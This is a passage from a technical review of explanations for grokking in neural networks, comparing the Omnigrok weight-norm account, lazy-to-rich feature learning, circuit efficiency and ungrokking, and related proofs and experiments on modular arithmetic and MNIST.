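Ootani (2026), in *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, used a transformer with only 11,856 weights, small enough to train hundreds of times. The task was addition modulo 10, with 80 of the 100 cells for training. Every run started from the same published language model, so a new random seed changed the data split and the order of the examples but not the starting weights. The share of runs that grokked rose and then collapsed as weight decay increased:

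| Weight decay | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share that grokked | 20% | 27% | 90% | 0% |

Ootani describes this as a sweep with ten seeds at each value, but ten runs cannot produce 27%, so that figure must come from a larger sample. Two sets of 300 runs at a decay of 0.01 gave 25% and 27%, and two sets of 100 at 0.1 gave 86% and 85%. Ootani estimates that a share based on ten seeds is uncertain by 15 to 30 percentage points either way. The difference between 20% and 27% is within that uncertainty, but the rise to 90% is much larger.

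"Grokked" here means that the best held-out accuracy reached at least 70%, with or without a long delay. At a decay of 0.1, training accuracy was only briefly ahead of held-out accuracy. The study is therefore better evidence about whether a network generalizes than about the boundary between comprehension and grokking.

Even rounding errors could change the outcome of a run. Ootani repeated 300 runs with the same seeds but a different number of processor threads, which changes only the order in which the computer adds numbers. This switched 49 runs between grokking and failing to grok, although the overall share that grokked hardly changed. In a phase diagram based on one run per setting, a single cell near a boundary is therefore weak evidence of that setting's usual outcome.

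The best settings also differ between networks. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) reports that roughly 90 to 100% of runs grokked at weight decays from 0.1 to 2 in a transformer with about 820,000 weights. None of Ootani's runs succeeded at a weight decay of 1, which is within that range.

Other networks have been more predictable. In *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025), all five seeds reached 100% accuracy on modular addition. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) covers 356 runs on two tasks and reports that the share of runs that grokked approached 100% at weight decays of 1 or more.

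## The view that the delay is the time the weight norm takes to fall

Weight decay often determines whether and when a network generalizes, but the effective loss and the equations for the race between embeddings and decoder leave it out. *Omnigrok*, by Liu and colleagues, makes weight decay central to its explanation of the delay. It argues that a network can fit its training set at any sufficiently large weight norm but generalizes well only in a limited range of norms. A network that groks first fits the training set at a norm above that range, and it fails on new examples until weight decay has shrunk its weights enough.

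Liu and colleagues called this mismatch between training and test loss "the cause" of grokking in the abstract of their preprint, but changed the wording to "a cause" in the abstract of the conference version, published in 2023.

### Loss at a fixed weight norm

As a point in space, a network's weights have a direction from the origin as well as a norm. Liu and colleagues fixed the norm at a value w and let training change only the direction, by rescaling the weights back to norm w after every step. Call the weights at which this training ends θ*(w). The reduced losses are the losses at that point:

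reduced training loss = ℓ_train(θ*(w))

reduced test loss = ℓ_test(θ*(w))

The first stands for the lowest training loss possible at norm w. The second is the test loss of the same network, which may not be the lowest possible at that norm.

They repeated this for many norms and expressed each as a multiple, α, of the norm of ordinary random starting weights.

Plotted against the norm, the reduced training loss looks like an L. It is high at small norms, where the network can't fit the training examples, then drops close to zero and stays there. The reduced test loss looks like a U. It is also high at small norms, reaches its minimum at a critical norm, w_c, and rises again at large norms, where the network fits the training examples but fails on the test examples. Liu and colleagues named this pattern the LU mechanism.

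Liu and colleagues called the range of norms around w_c the Goldilocks zone, a name the effective-theory paper had used for a range of training settings. The name comes from Stanislav Fort and Adam Scherlis, whose *The Goldilocks zone* (2018) describes a range of norms where the loss surface curves upward in unusually many directions. Fort and Scherlis linked this zone to successful training and conjectured that it contains many good starting points and end points. Liu and colleagues credit them with finding a shell of norms in which networks generalize better, which is related to the 2018 result but is not what Fort and Scherlis measured.

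The reduced losses also depend on the optimizer. Liu and colleagues treat the point where training stops as the best point at that norm, though they acknowledge that this is generally untrue for neural networks. On film reviews, their reduced training loss rose again at large norms, which they attribute to optimization problems. On the right arm of the U, where the training loss is flat at zero, many networks of the same norm fit equally well, and the definition doesn't specify which one to use. The test loss plotted there is that of whichever network the optimizer reached.

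### How long the norm takes to fall

Suppose a network starts at a norm w₀ above w_c. Training quickly finds nearby weights that fit the training examples, and the gradient of the training loss almost vanishes. Weight decay continues to multiply every weight by 1 − ηγ at each step, where η is the learning rate and γ the weight decay (λ in several other papers). If nothing else moves the weights, the norm after t steps is

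w(t) = w₀(1 − ηγ)^t ≈ w₀e^(−ηγt)

Setting w(t) equal to w_c and solving for t gives the delay:

t = ln(w₀/w_c) / (ηγ)

Halving the weight decay doubles the delay, but doubling the starting norm only adds ln 2/(ηγ) steps, because the norm shrinks exponentially. Without weight decay, the delay is infinite unless something else shrinks the weights. A network whose norm starts below w_c has no delay of this kind, because its training loss is still high and the gradient quickly moves it to weights that fit the data.

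Liu and colleagues first tested this with a "teacher" network whose random weights turned five input numbers into five output numbers. A "student" network of the same design, with two hidden layers of 100 units, started from different random weights. It learned to imitate the teacher from 100 examples and was tested on another 100. An answer counted as correct if its error was below 0.01.

The reduced losses had the expected shapes, and the test loss was lowest near α = 1. That was also the teacher's norm, so the position of this minimum may reflect the teacher more than any general property of networks.

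They then trained students without fixing the norm. Students that started at α = 0.5 generalized quickly whether the weight decay was 0, 0.03 or 1. Students that started at α = 2 never generalized without weight decay, generalized late with a decay of 0.03, and generalized sooner with a decay of 1. For these students w₀ is about 2w_c, and the learning rate was 0.0003, so the formula gives

t ≈ 0.693 / (0.0003 × 1) ≈ 2,300 steps for γ = 1

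t ≈ 0.693 / (0.0003 × 0.03) ≈ 77,000 steps for γ = 0.03

Both times fit within the 100,000 steps of each run, which agrees with the reported curves. A finer sweep of weight decays between 0.03 and 1 was a better test. The time to reach 95% accuracy on the test examples was inversely proportional to the weight decay, while the time to reach 95% on the training examples did not change.

The calculation assumes that weight decay acts directly on the weights. The paper lists Adam as the optimizer for this experiment, and Adam divides each weight's gradient by the gradient's recent typical size. Many versions of Adam implement "weight decay" as a penalty added to the loss, which *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) showed is not equivalent to direct decay. Once the network has fitted its training set, most of the gradient comes from the penalty. Adam then divides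 the penalty's gradient by its own typical size, so γ nearly cancels, and the weights should shrink at about the same speed whatever the value of γ. The inverse proportion in the results therefore suggests direct decay, as in AdamW, which Loshchilov and Hutter proposed and the *Omnigrok* experiments on images and modular addition used.

Even with AdamW, the rate is only approximately ηγ, so the step counts above are estimates. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured contraction rate of about 1.41ηγ.

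### Grokking on images, reviews and molecules

If the mechanism is general, any suitable network should grok when its weights start with too large a norm. Liu and colleagues tested this on three standard datasets, using far fewer training examples than usual. MNIST contains images of handwritten digits, IMDb contains film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and QM9 contains small molecules whose isotropic polarizability the network had to predict.

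| Dataset | Training examples | Starting norm α | Weight decay | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000 | up to 9 | several values | test accuracy rose long after the network fitted the training set |
| IMDb | 1,000 | 6 | 1 | fitted within about 100 steps, began to generalize at about 1,000 |
| QM9 | 200 | 3 | 0 | test loss fell sharply at about 10,000 steps |

The small training sets matter because the mismatch between training and test loss shrinks as the training set grows. On MNIST, a larger training set widened the range of weight norms that generalize, and the delay shortened or disappeared even for networks with enlarged starting weights. Below a critical number of images, no norm gave good test accuracy. On the full IMDb dataset, and on larger samples of QM9, training and test loss had similar shapes, so a large starting norm could not produce grokking in this way. The critical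 training set size can therefore be defined outside arithmetic, where the ideal embeddings aren't known in advance and the parallelogram theory doesn't apply.

The MNIST networks had three layers and were trained with squared error rather than cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. With cross-entropy, Liu and colleagues still found a delay, but they had to raise α to 100 and cut the training set to 200 images. Test accuracy climbed to between 30% and 40% early on, stayed there for a long time, and then reached 75%. This delayed improvement is much less dramatic than a rise from chance to perfect accuracy.

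Weight decay does not explain all of the MNIST results either. With α = 9, the time to reach 70% test accuracy was inversely proportional to the weight decay only for decays between about 0.1 and 1. At lower decays, networks generalized sooner than the formula predicts. One set of runs that showed grokking used a weight decay of 0.0001 and a learning rate of 0.001. With those settings, weight decay alone would shrink the norm by only 1% in 100,000 steps, so it can't have brought an enlarged network back to its ordinary norm. Liu and colleagues suggest that implicit regularization, a pressure on the weights that arises from training itself, may explain the faster generalization at low decays.

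The timing on IMDb is closer to what the formula predicts. With a learning rate of 0.001, direct decay would take about 1,800 steps to bring the norm from α = 6 to α = 1, and the network began to improve around step 1,000. However, the comparison run, which generalized early, had both ordinary starting weights and no weight decay, so comparing the two runs doesn't isolate the effect of the starting norm.

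QM9 is the hardest case for the formula. Neither the enlarged network nor the ordinary one was trained with weight decay, so the formula predicts an infinite delay, yet the enlarged network's test loss fell after about 10,000 steps. Liu and colleagues infer that implicit regularizers must exist. They may be right, but their inference assumes that a falling norm caused the improvement, which is the claim being tested.

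### The norm in modular addition

Liu and colleagues used a one-layer transformer for addition modulo 113. Its reduced losses were L-shaped and U-shaped for α between 0.1 and 4. The network had to train on about a quarter of the addition table to generalize.

They then trained it from ordinary starting weights on 30% of the table and varied the weight decay. The number of steps to reach 100% test accuracy was inversely proportional to the weight decay over roughly two orders of magnitude. Some of the four random seeds consistently took longer than others, but the same relation appeared to hold for each.

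*Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) shows the same pattern in a much simpler network with two layers of weights. The network was trained on addition modulo 97 with plain gradient descent, using the whole training set at each step, which avoided any complications from Adam. Raising the starting scale from 1 to 100 delayed generalization, and so did lowering the weight decay. In the basic run, the learning rate η was 0.002 and the weight decay γ was 0.0001, so the norm would need 1/(ηγ), or 5 million steps, to fall by a factor of e. The network fitted its training set within a million steps and generalized after about 10 million, which is the right order of magnitude.

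Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari (2020), in *On the training dynamics of deep networks with $L_2$ regularization*, had already found the same relation outside grokking, in ordinary image classification. The number of steps to the best test accuracy was proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the strength of the penalty on the weights, and to 1/(ηλ) with plain stochastic gradient descent, where η is the learning rate. This held over six orders of magnitude of ηλ. Liu and colleagues call the result "strikingly similar" to theirs, and it supports the view that weight decay sets the time to generalization. But the later spectral theory of Pracher and colleagues also gives a time proportional to 1/(ηλ), and it attributes the delay to the slow strengthening of features. A delay proportional to 1/γ is therefore good evidence that weight decay drives generalization, but weaker evidence that generalization depends on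 the norm falling.

In the transformer, the measured norm first rose, peaked while the network was overfitting, and had fallen below its starting value by the time the network generalized. The w₀ in the formula should therefore be the norm when the network has memorized its training set, not the norm at the start, and Truong and colleagues define it this way in their version of the law. In their experiments, the squared norm at memorization was 7.5 to 28.5 times the squared norm after grokking. The norm therefore fell by a factor of 2.7 to 5.3, and the logarithm of that factor ranges only from about 1.0 to 1.7. Most of the variation in the delay must then come from the learning rate and weight decay rather than from how far the norm has to fall.

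Liu and colleagues also changed the norm directly, by shrinking the transformer's starting weights to α = 0.8 and rescaling the weights after every step to hold the norm there. Training and test accuracy then rose almost together, so the delay nearly disappeared.

This is their best evidence that the norm matters, because they intervened on the norm instead of watching it fall. But they tested only one value. Holding the norm at 0.8 also prevents its early rise, so the network never reaches the high-norm weights at which it would otherwise memorize. The result doesn't show whether a network held at a larger norm would fail to generalize or just take longer. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) later addressed that question in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* by holding the norm at several values.

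### Why arithmetic groks from ordinary starting weights

Enlarging the starting weights can make a network grok on images, but Liu and colleagues concede that this "seems a bit artificial". It also doesn't explain the original observation that networks grok on modular addition without any enlargement. They explain that observation by proposing that w_c depends on the quality of the embeddings.

In the toy addition model with ten numbers, if the embeddings are evenly spaced on a line, all pairs with the same sum give the decoder the same input, so it has only 19 inputs to label. If the embeddings are random, the 55 pairs give 55 different inputs, and the decoder has to label each one separately. Liu and colleagues argue that labeling more inputs requires a larger norm. A starting norm that suits random embeddings is then too large for evenly spaced ones, so the network effectively begins with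 enlarged weights.

To study how the norm and the embeddings change together, they summarized the embeddings by one number, the representation messiness m:

R = m R_random + (1 − m) R_linear

Here R_random is the set of random starting embeddings (m = 1), and R_linear is the evenly spaced line (m = 0). For many combinations of m and decoder norm w, the researchers held both fixed, trained only the direction of the decoder's weights, and recorded the training and test losses. Changing m had only a weak effect on the training loss but a strong effect on the test loss.

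On a map with the norm along one axis and messiness along the other, the training loss is high at small norms and nearly zero at large norms. The edge between these regions slants, because messier embeddings need a larger norm for the decoder to fit the training set. Liu and colleagues use this map to describe grokking in three stages:

1. The network starts with messy embeddings and quickly moves to a norm large enough to memorize the training set.
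2. The training loss is now almost zero, so the embeddings hardly move. Weight decay slowly reduces the norm until the network reaches the edge.
3. At the edge, any further fall in the norm would raise the training loss unless the embeddings became more orderly. The gradient pushes towards a larger norm and tidier embeddings, and weight decay pushes towards a smaller norm. The net effect is a slow slide along the edge towards orderly embeddings, where the network generalizes.

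Measure the norm on a logarithmic scale, and let L be the total distance it has to fall, h the messiness that has to disappear, and θ the angle between the edge and the norm axis. If the embeddings and the decoder learn at the same rate η, the total time is

t = (L + h tan θ) / (ηγ)

If the embeddings are already orderly, h is zero and L is ln(w₀/w_c), so the formula reduces to the earlier one. Messy embeddings add time, and they add more when the edge is steep, because less of weight decay's pull then points along it.

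The angle also helps explain why more data shorten the wait. Liu and colleagues traced the edge for training sets of 25, 35, 45 and 55 examples. The edge led to the generalizing solution with 45 or 55 examples, and was less steep with 55 than with 45. It never reached that solution with 25 or 35, so no amount of training would be enough.

This joins the norm account to the earlier account based on embeddings. Once a fast decoder has memorized the training set, the springs between embeddings have almost no force, and the effective-loss theory does not explain why the embeddings would keep moving. The new account says that weight decay restores the force by making memorization harder to sustain. The network still generalizes because its embeddings become orderly, and the falling norm causes them to do so.

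Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the route on the map is partly a thought experiment. It assumes that the direction of the decoder's weights adjusts much faster than the norm or the embeddings, and that the embeddings move in a straight line from their random positions to the orderly ones. The rise and fall of the norm in the transformer fits this route, but doesn't show that messy embeddings caused it. An experiment described earlier found that transformers with frozen random embeddings can also grok. Their embeddings can't become more orderly, so the representations in some later layer would have to do so instead.

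Liu and colleagues made an analogous map for MNIST. Its inputs ranged from raw images, at the messy end, to orderly ones in which every pixel equaled the image's label, so that a picture of a 2 became a grid of 2s. Both losses barely depended on where the inputs lay in this range. Liu and colleagues concluded that raw images are already a nearly ideal representation. Better features might raise test accuracy from 95% to 100% on MNIST, whereas in arithmetic they raise it from chance to 100%. A network with ordinary starting weights can therefore generalize on MNIST while it is still fitting the training set.

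Some of the difference between the two maps may come from the amount of data rather than the quality of the representation. The MNIST map used all 60,000 training images, and the same paper shows that a large training set removes most of the mismatch between training and test loss.

### Why the test loss would be U-shaped

The account depends on test loss rising at large norms, and Liu and colleagues describe the U shape as "empirically common rather than provably universal". They reconcile it with double descent, where test loss falls a second time, by changing what the loss is plotted against. Double descent is usually plotted against the number of weights. When the loss is plotted against the norm instead, the single U returns, but they can cite this result only for linear regression.

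Lyu and colleagues object that *Omnigrok* gives little reason for a narrow range of good norms to exist. In many common ReLU networks, multiplying every weight by the same positive number c multiplies every output by a power of c. With two layers of weights, for example, doubling all the weights makes every logit four times as large. The highest logit is still the highest, so the network gives the same answers. If such a network can represent a solution to modular addition at one norm, it can therefore represent the same solution at every other norm.

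The objection doesn't apply to the vertical part of the L or the left arm of the U. Loss can depend on the size of the outputs as well as their order, so a small norm can still cause a high loss, which accounts for both. The objection also doesn't apply to the teacher and student networks, which used tanh, a nonlinear step for which the scaling rule fails. But the right arm is the part that explains grokking, and for ReLU classifiers it must come from the solutions that training finds at large norms, since good solutions exist there too. Lyu and colleagues prove that, for large starting weights and small weight decay, a sharp change occurs at a time close to (1/λ) ln α. This has the same form as the *Omnigrok* delay, but they derive it from a change in how the network learns, without assuming a special range of norms.

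Liu and Tegmark, who co-wrote *Omnigrok*, later criticized the norm as a measure of complexity. *Grokking as Compression* (Liu, Zhong and Tegmark, 2023) points out that a network made only of linear steps can represent only a single linear map, however large its norm. The paper instead proposes the linear mapping number, roughly the number of different linear maps needed to reproduce what a network does across its inputs.

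The linear mapping number is computed by moving in a straight line from one input to another and checking how close the network's output stays to a straight line. Two inputs count as sharing a linear map if the output between them is nearly straight. On addition modulo 31, permutations of four objects and a task on five-digit binary numbers, the linear mapping number fell steadily between memorization and generalization. Over that period, its relation to test loss was close to linear, while the weight norm's was complicated and nonlinear.

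These results make the norm a poor measure of how close a network is to generalizing, but they don't rule it out as a cause of generalization. Weight decay could still force the network into a simpler computation by shrinking its weights.

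## Rival explanations of the delay: late feature learning and competing circuits

If the delay is the time the weight norm takes to fall, a network shouldn't grok while its norm is rising. *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* (Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues, 2023) reports a network that fitted its training set first and generalized later, even though its norm increased during training. The network had one hidden layer of 100 neurons and learned addition modulo 23 by plain gradient descent on squared error, without weight decay.

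The test was easy because the network trained on 90% of the table, and most of the roughly 53 cells left for testing had their mirror image (b + a for a + b) in the training set. But a counterexample only requires the delay to occur, and Kumar and colleagues saw the same curves for most other moduli they tried.

### Fitting first and learning features later

Kumar and colleagues attribute the delay to a change in how the network learns. While the weights w stay close to their starting values w₀, the output for an input x is approximately

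f(w, x) ≈ f(w₀, x) + ∇f(w₀, x) · (w − w₀)

In lazy training, the weights stay close to their initial values w₀. The gradient ∇f(w₀, x), which lists how much the output would change with each weight, then works as a fixed set of features of x, and training changes only how they are combined. In rich training, the weights move far enough to change the features.

A lazy network generalizes by similarity. Its neural tangent kernel (NTK) scores how alike two inputs are by multiplying their gradients:

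K(x, x′) = ∇f(w₀, x) · ∇f(w₀, x′)

A lazy network does well on new examples if its random starting weights happen to give a kernel that suits the task. Otherwise it can fit the training set and still fail on new examples until its features change.

To control this, Kumar and colleagues multiply the network's output by a laziness parameter, α (*Omnigrok* used the same letter for the starting norm). When α is large, moving the weights slightly changes the output a lot, so the network can fit its training set before its features have changed much. The researchers also subtract the starting output, which would otherwise be enormous, and divide the learning rate by α² so that the output begins to change at the same speed for every α.

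Larger starting weights also make a network lazier. In a two-layer network, the relative distance the weights moved depended on σ²α, where σ is the scale of the starting weights. Kumar and colleagues therefore accept that a large starting norm causes a delay, but deny that the delay occurs because generalizing solutions have small norms.

They tested this by changing α without changing the starting weights. Lowering α removed the delay on MNIST, in the teacher and student networks from *Omnigrok*, and in a one-layer transformer learning modular addition. This is good evidence that the starting norm is only one of several ways to control the delay. It doesn't rule out a role for the norm later in training, since the transformer also had weight decay.

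### A task where the features can be followed

Kumar and colleagues worked out the details on a simpler task. The input x is a list of D random numbers, and the target is y = ½(β · x)², which depends on x only along one direction, β. The network averages N neurons:

f(x) = (α/N) Σ φ(w_i · x), where φ(h) = h + (ε/2)h²

The number ε sets how strongly each neuron responds to squares. Write w̄ for the average of the neurons' weight vectors and M for the average of the matrices w_i w_iᵀ. Then

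f(x) = αw̄ · x + (αε/2) xᵀMx

The target has no linear part, so a network that fits it perfectly must have w̄ = 0 and M = ββᵀ/(αε). Its neurons must all point along β or −β, with weights that average to zero.

At the start the neurons point in random directions, and the kernel's eigenvalue is 1/D for linear functions but only 2ε²/D² for the quadratic part that singles out β. The eigenvalue sets how readily a lazy network learns a function, so a lazy network needs on the order of D² examples to learn the target, while a network that changes its features can learn it from on the order of D. With a training set between these sizes, the network has to learn new features to generalize, and it groks if it learns them late.

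The test loss splits into three parts:

test loss = ¼(|β|²/D − αε Tr M/D)² + |αεM − ββᵀ|²/(2D²) + α²|w̄|²/D

The first part measures whether the weights have the right overall size, the second whether they point along β, and the third how much of the output is linear. In a run that grokked, the linear part grew first and pushed the test loss up, because the network was using linear functions to fit a quadratic target. After about 1,000 to 2,000 passes through the training set, the neurons began to turn towards β and the test loss fell. The norm rose here too, again without weight decay.

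As expected, the network failed to generalize with 50 training examples, grokked with 120, and showed no real gap between training and test loss with 500. A smaller ε lengthened the delay but gave a lower final test loss, because poor starting features forced the network to learn better ones.

Kumar and colleagues also created grokking by choosing the labels. They used eigenvectors of the starting kernel as targets, ranked from easiest to hardest for a lazy network to learn. The network generalized at once on the first, grokked on the 70th, and never generalized on the 100th.

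Their theory gives no formula for the length of the delay or the amount of data needed. It also fits the transformer less well. The transformer still grokked even though its loss soon departed from that of its lazy approximation. They concede that a transition from lazy to rich training is sufficient but not necessary for delayed generalization. They suspect that weight decay pushes a network out of lazy training. In the transformer, raising the weight decay from 1 to 5 removed the delay, and raising α from 0.5 to 1.4 brought it back.

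### Competition between two circuits

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, give weight decay a larger role. They propose that a network that groks contains two kinds of circuit, one that memorizes the training examples and one that computes the general rule. A circuit is more efficient if it produces the same logits with a smaller weight norm.

Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the correct logit grows, so training pushes the logits up even when every training answer is already right. Weight decay, meanwhile, shrinks the weights. Together they favor efficient circuits, which produce large logits with small weights. The network learns the memorizing circuit first because it is faster to learn. If the generalizing circuit is more efficient, training then strengthens it while the memorizing circuit weakens, and test accuracy rises.

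Varma and colleagues checked this reasoning in a simulation with two lookup tables, each multiplied by a strength that training adjusts. Both tables were right on the training examples, but the memorizing table gave wrong answers with high confidence on the test examples. Grokking occurred when the generalizing table was learned more slowly and needed half the norm of the memorizing table. When the generalizing table needed more norm than the memorizing one, its strength never grew. When both were learned equally fast, there was no delay. The simulation shows that these conditions are enough to produce grokking, but a real network might not meet them.

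The theory's main predictions concern the size of the training set. Each extra example is one more thing to memorize, so the memorizing circuit should need more norm as the training set grows, but the generalizing circuit should need no more because its rule already covers the new examples. The two circuits should be equally efficient at some critical dataset size, and above it training should favor the generalizing circuit. Changing the strength of weight decay shouldn't change the critical size, because it doesn't change which circuit is more efficient.

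To measure efficiency, Varma and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. They used random labels to get networks that could only memorize, and large training sets to get networks that relied almost entirely on the general rule. To produce the same logit, the memorizing networks needed a larger weight norm as the training set grew, but the generalizing networks did not. Efficiency varied a lot between random seeds, and the most efficient memorizing networks were more efficient than the generalizing ones.

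#### Ungrokking

If a small training set favours memorization, a network that has already grokked should stop generalizing when it is trained further on too few examples. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They trained networks on the whole addition table and then on subsets of it. Below a certain subset size, test accuracy fell sharply from near perfect to near zero, while training accuracy stayed at 100%. The curves of test accuracy against subset size were nearly the same for different weight decays, as predicted. Ungrokking also occurred on other modular arithmetic and permutation tasks, and in most of them weight decay did not affect the threshold.

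This result is the strongest evidence for circuit efficiency, because the theory predicted an effect that nobody had reported. It also distinguishes the theory from the effective-loss account, in which embeddings that already form a line have zero effective loss, so removing training pairs would leave them in place. For the network to stop using a rule that still fits every remaining example, something must actively favour memorization.

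#### Semi-grokking

When the training set is near the critical size, the two circuits might coexist in the network and produce a late rise to moderate test accuracy, which Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking. They trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 of the 12,769 cells in the addition table, and at least six clearly semi-grokked. One of these reached 83% test accuracy.

Many more networks stayed at a middling accuracy for millions of steps before generalizing fully. In one run, test accuracy stayed near 55% for about 10 million steps, then rose to 100% as the norm suddenly dropped. Varma and colleagues suggest that training had produced a more efficient generalizing circuit. They also guess that many of the semi-grokked networks would have generalized fully with more training, so it is unclear how many had reached a balance.

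Semi-grokking is a weaker test than ungrokking, because the theory also allows one circuit to dominate completely. The two experiments also give different critical sizes. A network trained from scratch had about 70% test accuracy with around 2,000 examples, but networks that had already grokked had that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is "an oversimplified concept", because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits the network learns.

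Varma and colleagues also leave open why the generalizing circuit is slower to learn, although their explanation of the delay depends on it. Their theory does not explain why some networks grok without weight decay, but they suggest that gradient descent itself may exert a similar pressure towards efficient circuits.

Kumar and colleagues reject the efficiency claim because their generalizing networks ended with larger norms. But they trained those networks with squared error and no weight decay, while Varma and colleagues' theory is about cross-entropy with weight decay. The counterexample shows that efficiency can't explain every case of grokking, but it doesn't give another explanation for ungrokking in the transformers.

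### What the proofs cover

The sharp change that Lyu and colleagues proved is the end of a lazy phase. Their network starts at a large multiple α of some fixed weights, θ_init. At first, a small weight decay λ shrinks the weights but hardly changes their direction:

θ(t) ≈ αe^(−λt) θ_init

Kumar and colleagues propose that the network stays lazy while the factor αe^(−λt) is large, because a slight change of direction is then enough to fit the training set. The lazy approximation breaks down when the factor reaches 1, at time (1/λ) ln α.

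For classification, according to the theorem, the network gives the same answers just before this time as the largest-margin classifier built on its starting features. The margin is the distance between the boundary and the nearest training examples. Soon after this time, the direction of the weights comes close to satisfying the first-order conditions for the largest margin that the network itself could achieve. The transition is sharp because, with a large enough α, the intervals before and after this time can be as small a fraction of the waiting time as one likes.

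The theorem applies to two-class problems with an exponential loss, and a parallel theorem covers regression with squared error. Both assume infinitely small training steps, a starting output of zero, and a smooth network whose output scales with a fixed power of its weights. Smoothness excludes ReLU, so the theorem doesn't cover Lyu and colleagues' own modular addition network. Meeting the first-order conditions also doesn't guarantee that the network reaches the largest margin.

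Whether the change helps depends on the task. In one example, the network has 256 training examples, each with 100,000 inputs, and only three of those inputs determine the answer. The network's lazy solution spreads weight over many inputs, and standard bounds suggest it needs roughly 300,000 examples, ignoring constants. The later solution concentrates on a few inputs and needs roughly 100 examples, so the network groks. Lyu and colleagues then built a task that suited the lazy solution. The network reached 100% test accuracy early and later fell to nearly 50%, which they call "misgrokking". Weight decay had moved the network towards a solution with a smaller norm for its margin but lower test accuracy.

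They also trained a model to fill in a 97 × 97 multiplication table from 5% of its entries. They proved that in the lazy phase, the model fits the known entries and fills in zero for all the others. In the experiment, the model fitted the known entries within about ten steps and recovered the table after about a million. With their settings, the formula gives about 230,000 steps, which is reasonably close given that the result holds exactly only as α goes to infinity.

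#### How weight decay could drive feature learning

The spectral theory of Pracher and colleagues, from September 2026, explains why features would keep changing after the network has fitted its training set. Weight decay prevents a perfect fit. Suppose the kernel gives some component of the target a strength Λ. In a network with one hidden layer and fixed features, the fraction of that component left unfitted is

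2λ / (Λ + 2λ)

where λ is the weight decay, adjusted for the scaling of the loss. A component with strength 198λ is 99% fitted, but one with strength 2λ is only half fitted. The network can give the right answer to every training example and still have a large relative error in the components its features represent badly.

That error then strengthens the features. For a component of size y, the theory gives

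dΛ/dt = 2λ [ay/(Λ + 2λ) − Λ]

The first term is growth driven by the remaining error, and the second is shrinkage from weight decay. The number a measures how much correcting the error strengthens the feature. Because λ multiplies both terms, weak weight decay slows both growth and shrinkage, which gives the 1/(ηλ) delay. Test accuracy can still jump, because a prediction becomes correct only when the correct logit exceeds the largest incorrect one, and many held-out examples may reach that point at about the same time.

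Pracher and colleagues prove the formula for the leftover error in networks trained with squared error and weight decay, as long as the kernel stays fixed and the output scales with a power of the weights. Biases and standard attention break the scaling condition. A second theorem shows that, in the simplified equation, components present in the target settle at a positive strength while the others fade. In that equation, each component evolves alone and a is constant and positive. They assume that a is positive rather than deriving it, so they haven't proved that a real network's features must grow.

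In a small network learning addition modulo 97, wave-like patterns in the network's kernel grew stronger between steps 3,000 and 20,000. Training accuracy was already at its maximum for much of that time.

The timing of the delay doesn't favor this mechanism over others. Pracher and colleagues cite a 2026 proof by Xu and colleagues that ridge regression can grok, and Kim's derivation of the same 1/(ηλ) timescale in linear models. Ridge regression learns weights for fixed features, with a penalty on the size of the weights, so its delay can't come from feature learning. These results don't explain how a neural network builds the features it needs for modular addition.

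#### Measuring the representation and the readout separately

In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) split a network into an encoder, which turns an input into a representation, and a readout, the final linear layer that turns the representation into logits. At intervals during training, they fit a fresh readout to the current representation. If the fresh readout does better on held-out examples than the network's own, the representation contains useful structure that the network isn't yet using.

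They applied this and several geometric measures to modular addition, permutations of five objects, and a task whose answer depends on three of 40 binary inputs. The representation improved gradually even before test accuracy rose, while the readout favoured the training examples. This contradicts a strict version of the lazy-to-rich account, in which features stay fixed and then suddenly begin to change. It fits a looser version in which features change slowly from the start, since they are exactly fixed only in the limit of infinite α.

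Chou and colleagues reach a different conclusion about the MNIST example in *Omnigrok*. The unusual training setup first damages the representation, and they attribute the apparent delay in generalization to this damage and a poorly matched readout. If they are right, the MNIST result is weak evidence that networks grok images and arithmetic for the same reason.

### What drives the change

Most of these accounts agree with the MIT papers that a network first finds a quick fit that doesn't generalize and then slowly changes its representation. Chou and colleagues' slow encoder and fast readout closely resemble the 2022 race between embeddings and decoder. The accounts differ over what moves the network after it has fitted the training set, and therefore over what should happen without weight decay:

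| Account | What drives generalization | Without weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Effective theory | Attraction between embedding sums that share a label | Can generalize if the decoder learns slowly |
| *Omnigrok* | A fall in the weight norm | Needs another pressure that lowers the norm |
| Kumar and colleagues | Remaining training error, which slowly changes the features | Can grok, even with a rising norm |
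| Varma and colleagues | A shift of norm to the more efficient circuit | Needs another pressure towards efficiency |
| Lyu and colleagues | Shrinking weights, which end the lazy phase | Generalized in their modular addition experiment, but less sharply |
| Pracher and colleagues | Error that weight decay leaves in weak features | This source of error disappears |

More than one of these drivers may act in the same network. Kumar and colleagues' transformer responded to both α and weight decay, and slow feature learning could end in an efficient circuit. The accounts conflict most sharply when an experimenter holds a network's weight norm above the range that *Omnigrok* identifies. *Omnigrok* implies that the network will keep failing to generalize, while Kumar and colleagues' account allows it to generalize as long as its features can still change.

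## Whether the weight norm causes the delay

*Omnigrok* held the norm of a transformer at a single low value and the delay nearly disappeared, which left open what a higher value would do. Later researchers have argued about four different claims:

- The norm must fall before a network can generalize late.
- Networks grok at one particular norm.
- The norm sets how long grokking takes.
- The norm only accompanies some other change, which is the real cause.

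If a network groks while its weight norm rises, then grokking doesn't require the norm to fall, but the norm could still affect when grokking happens.

### Whether the norm has to fall

Kumar and colleagues' network grokked while its weight norm rose, so grokking does not always require a falling norm. But a defender of *Omnigrok* could call this a special case, because the network used squared error and trained on an unusually large share of the addition table.

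Golechha (2024), in *Progress Measures for Grokking on Real-world Tasks*, made the norm rise deliberately. The experiment followed the *Omnigrok* setup for handwritten digits, with 1,000 training images and starting weights eight times their usual size. Golechha then changed the loss L to

L′ = L − δ‖w‖²

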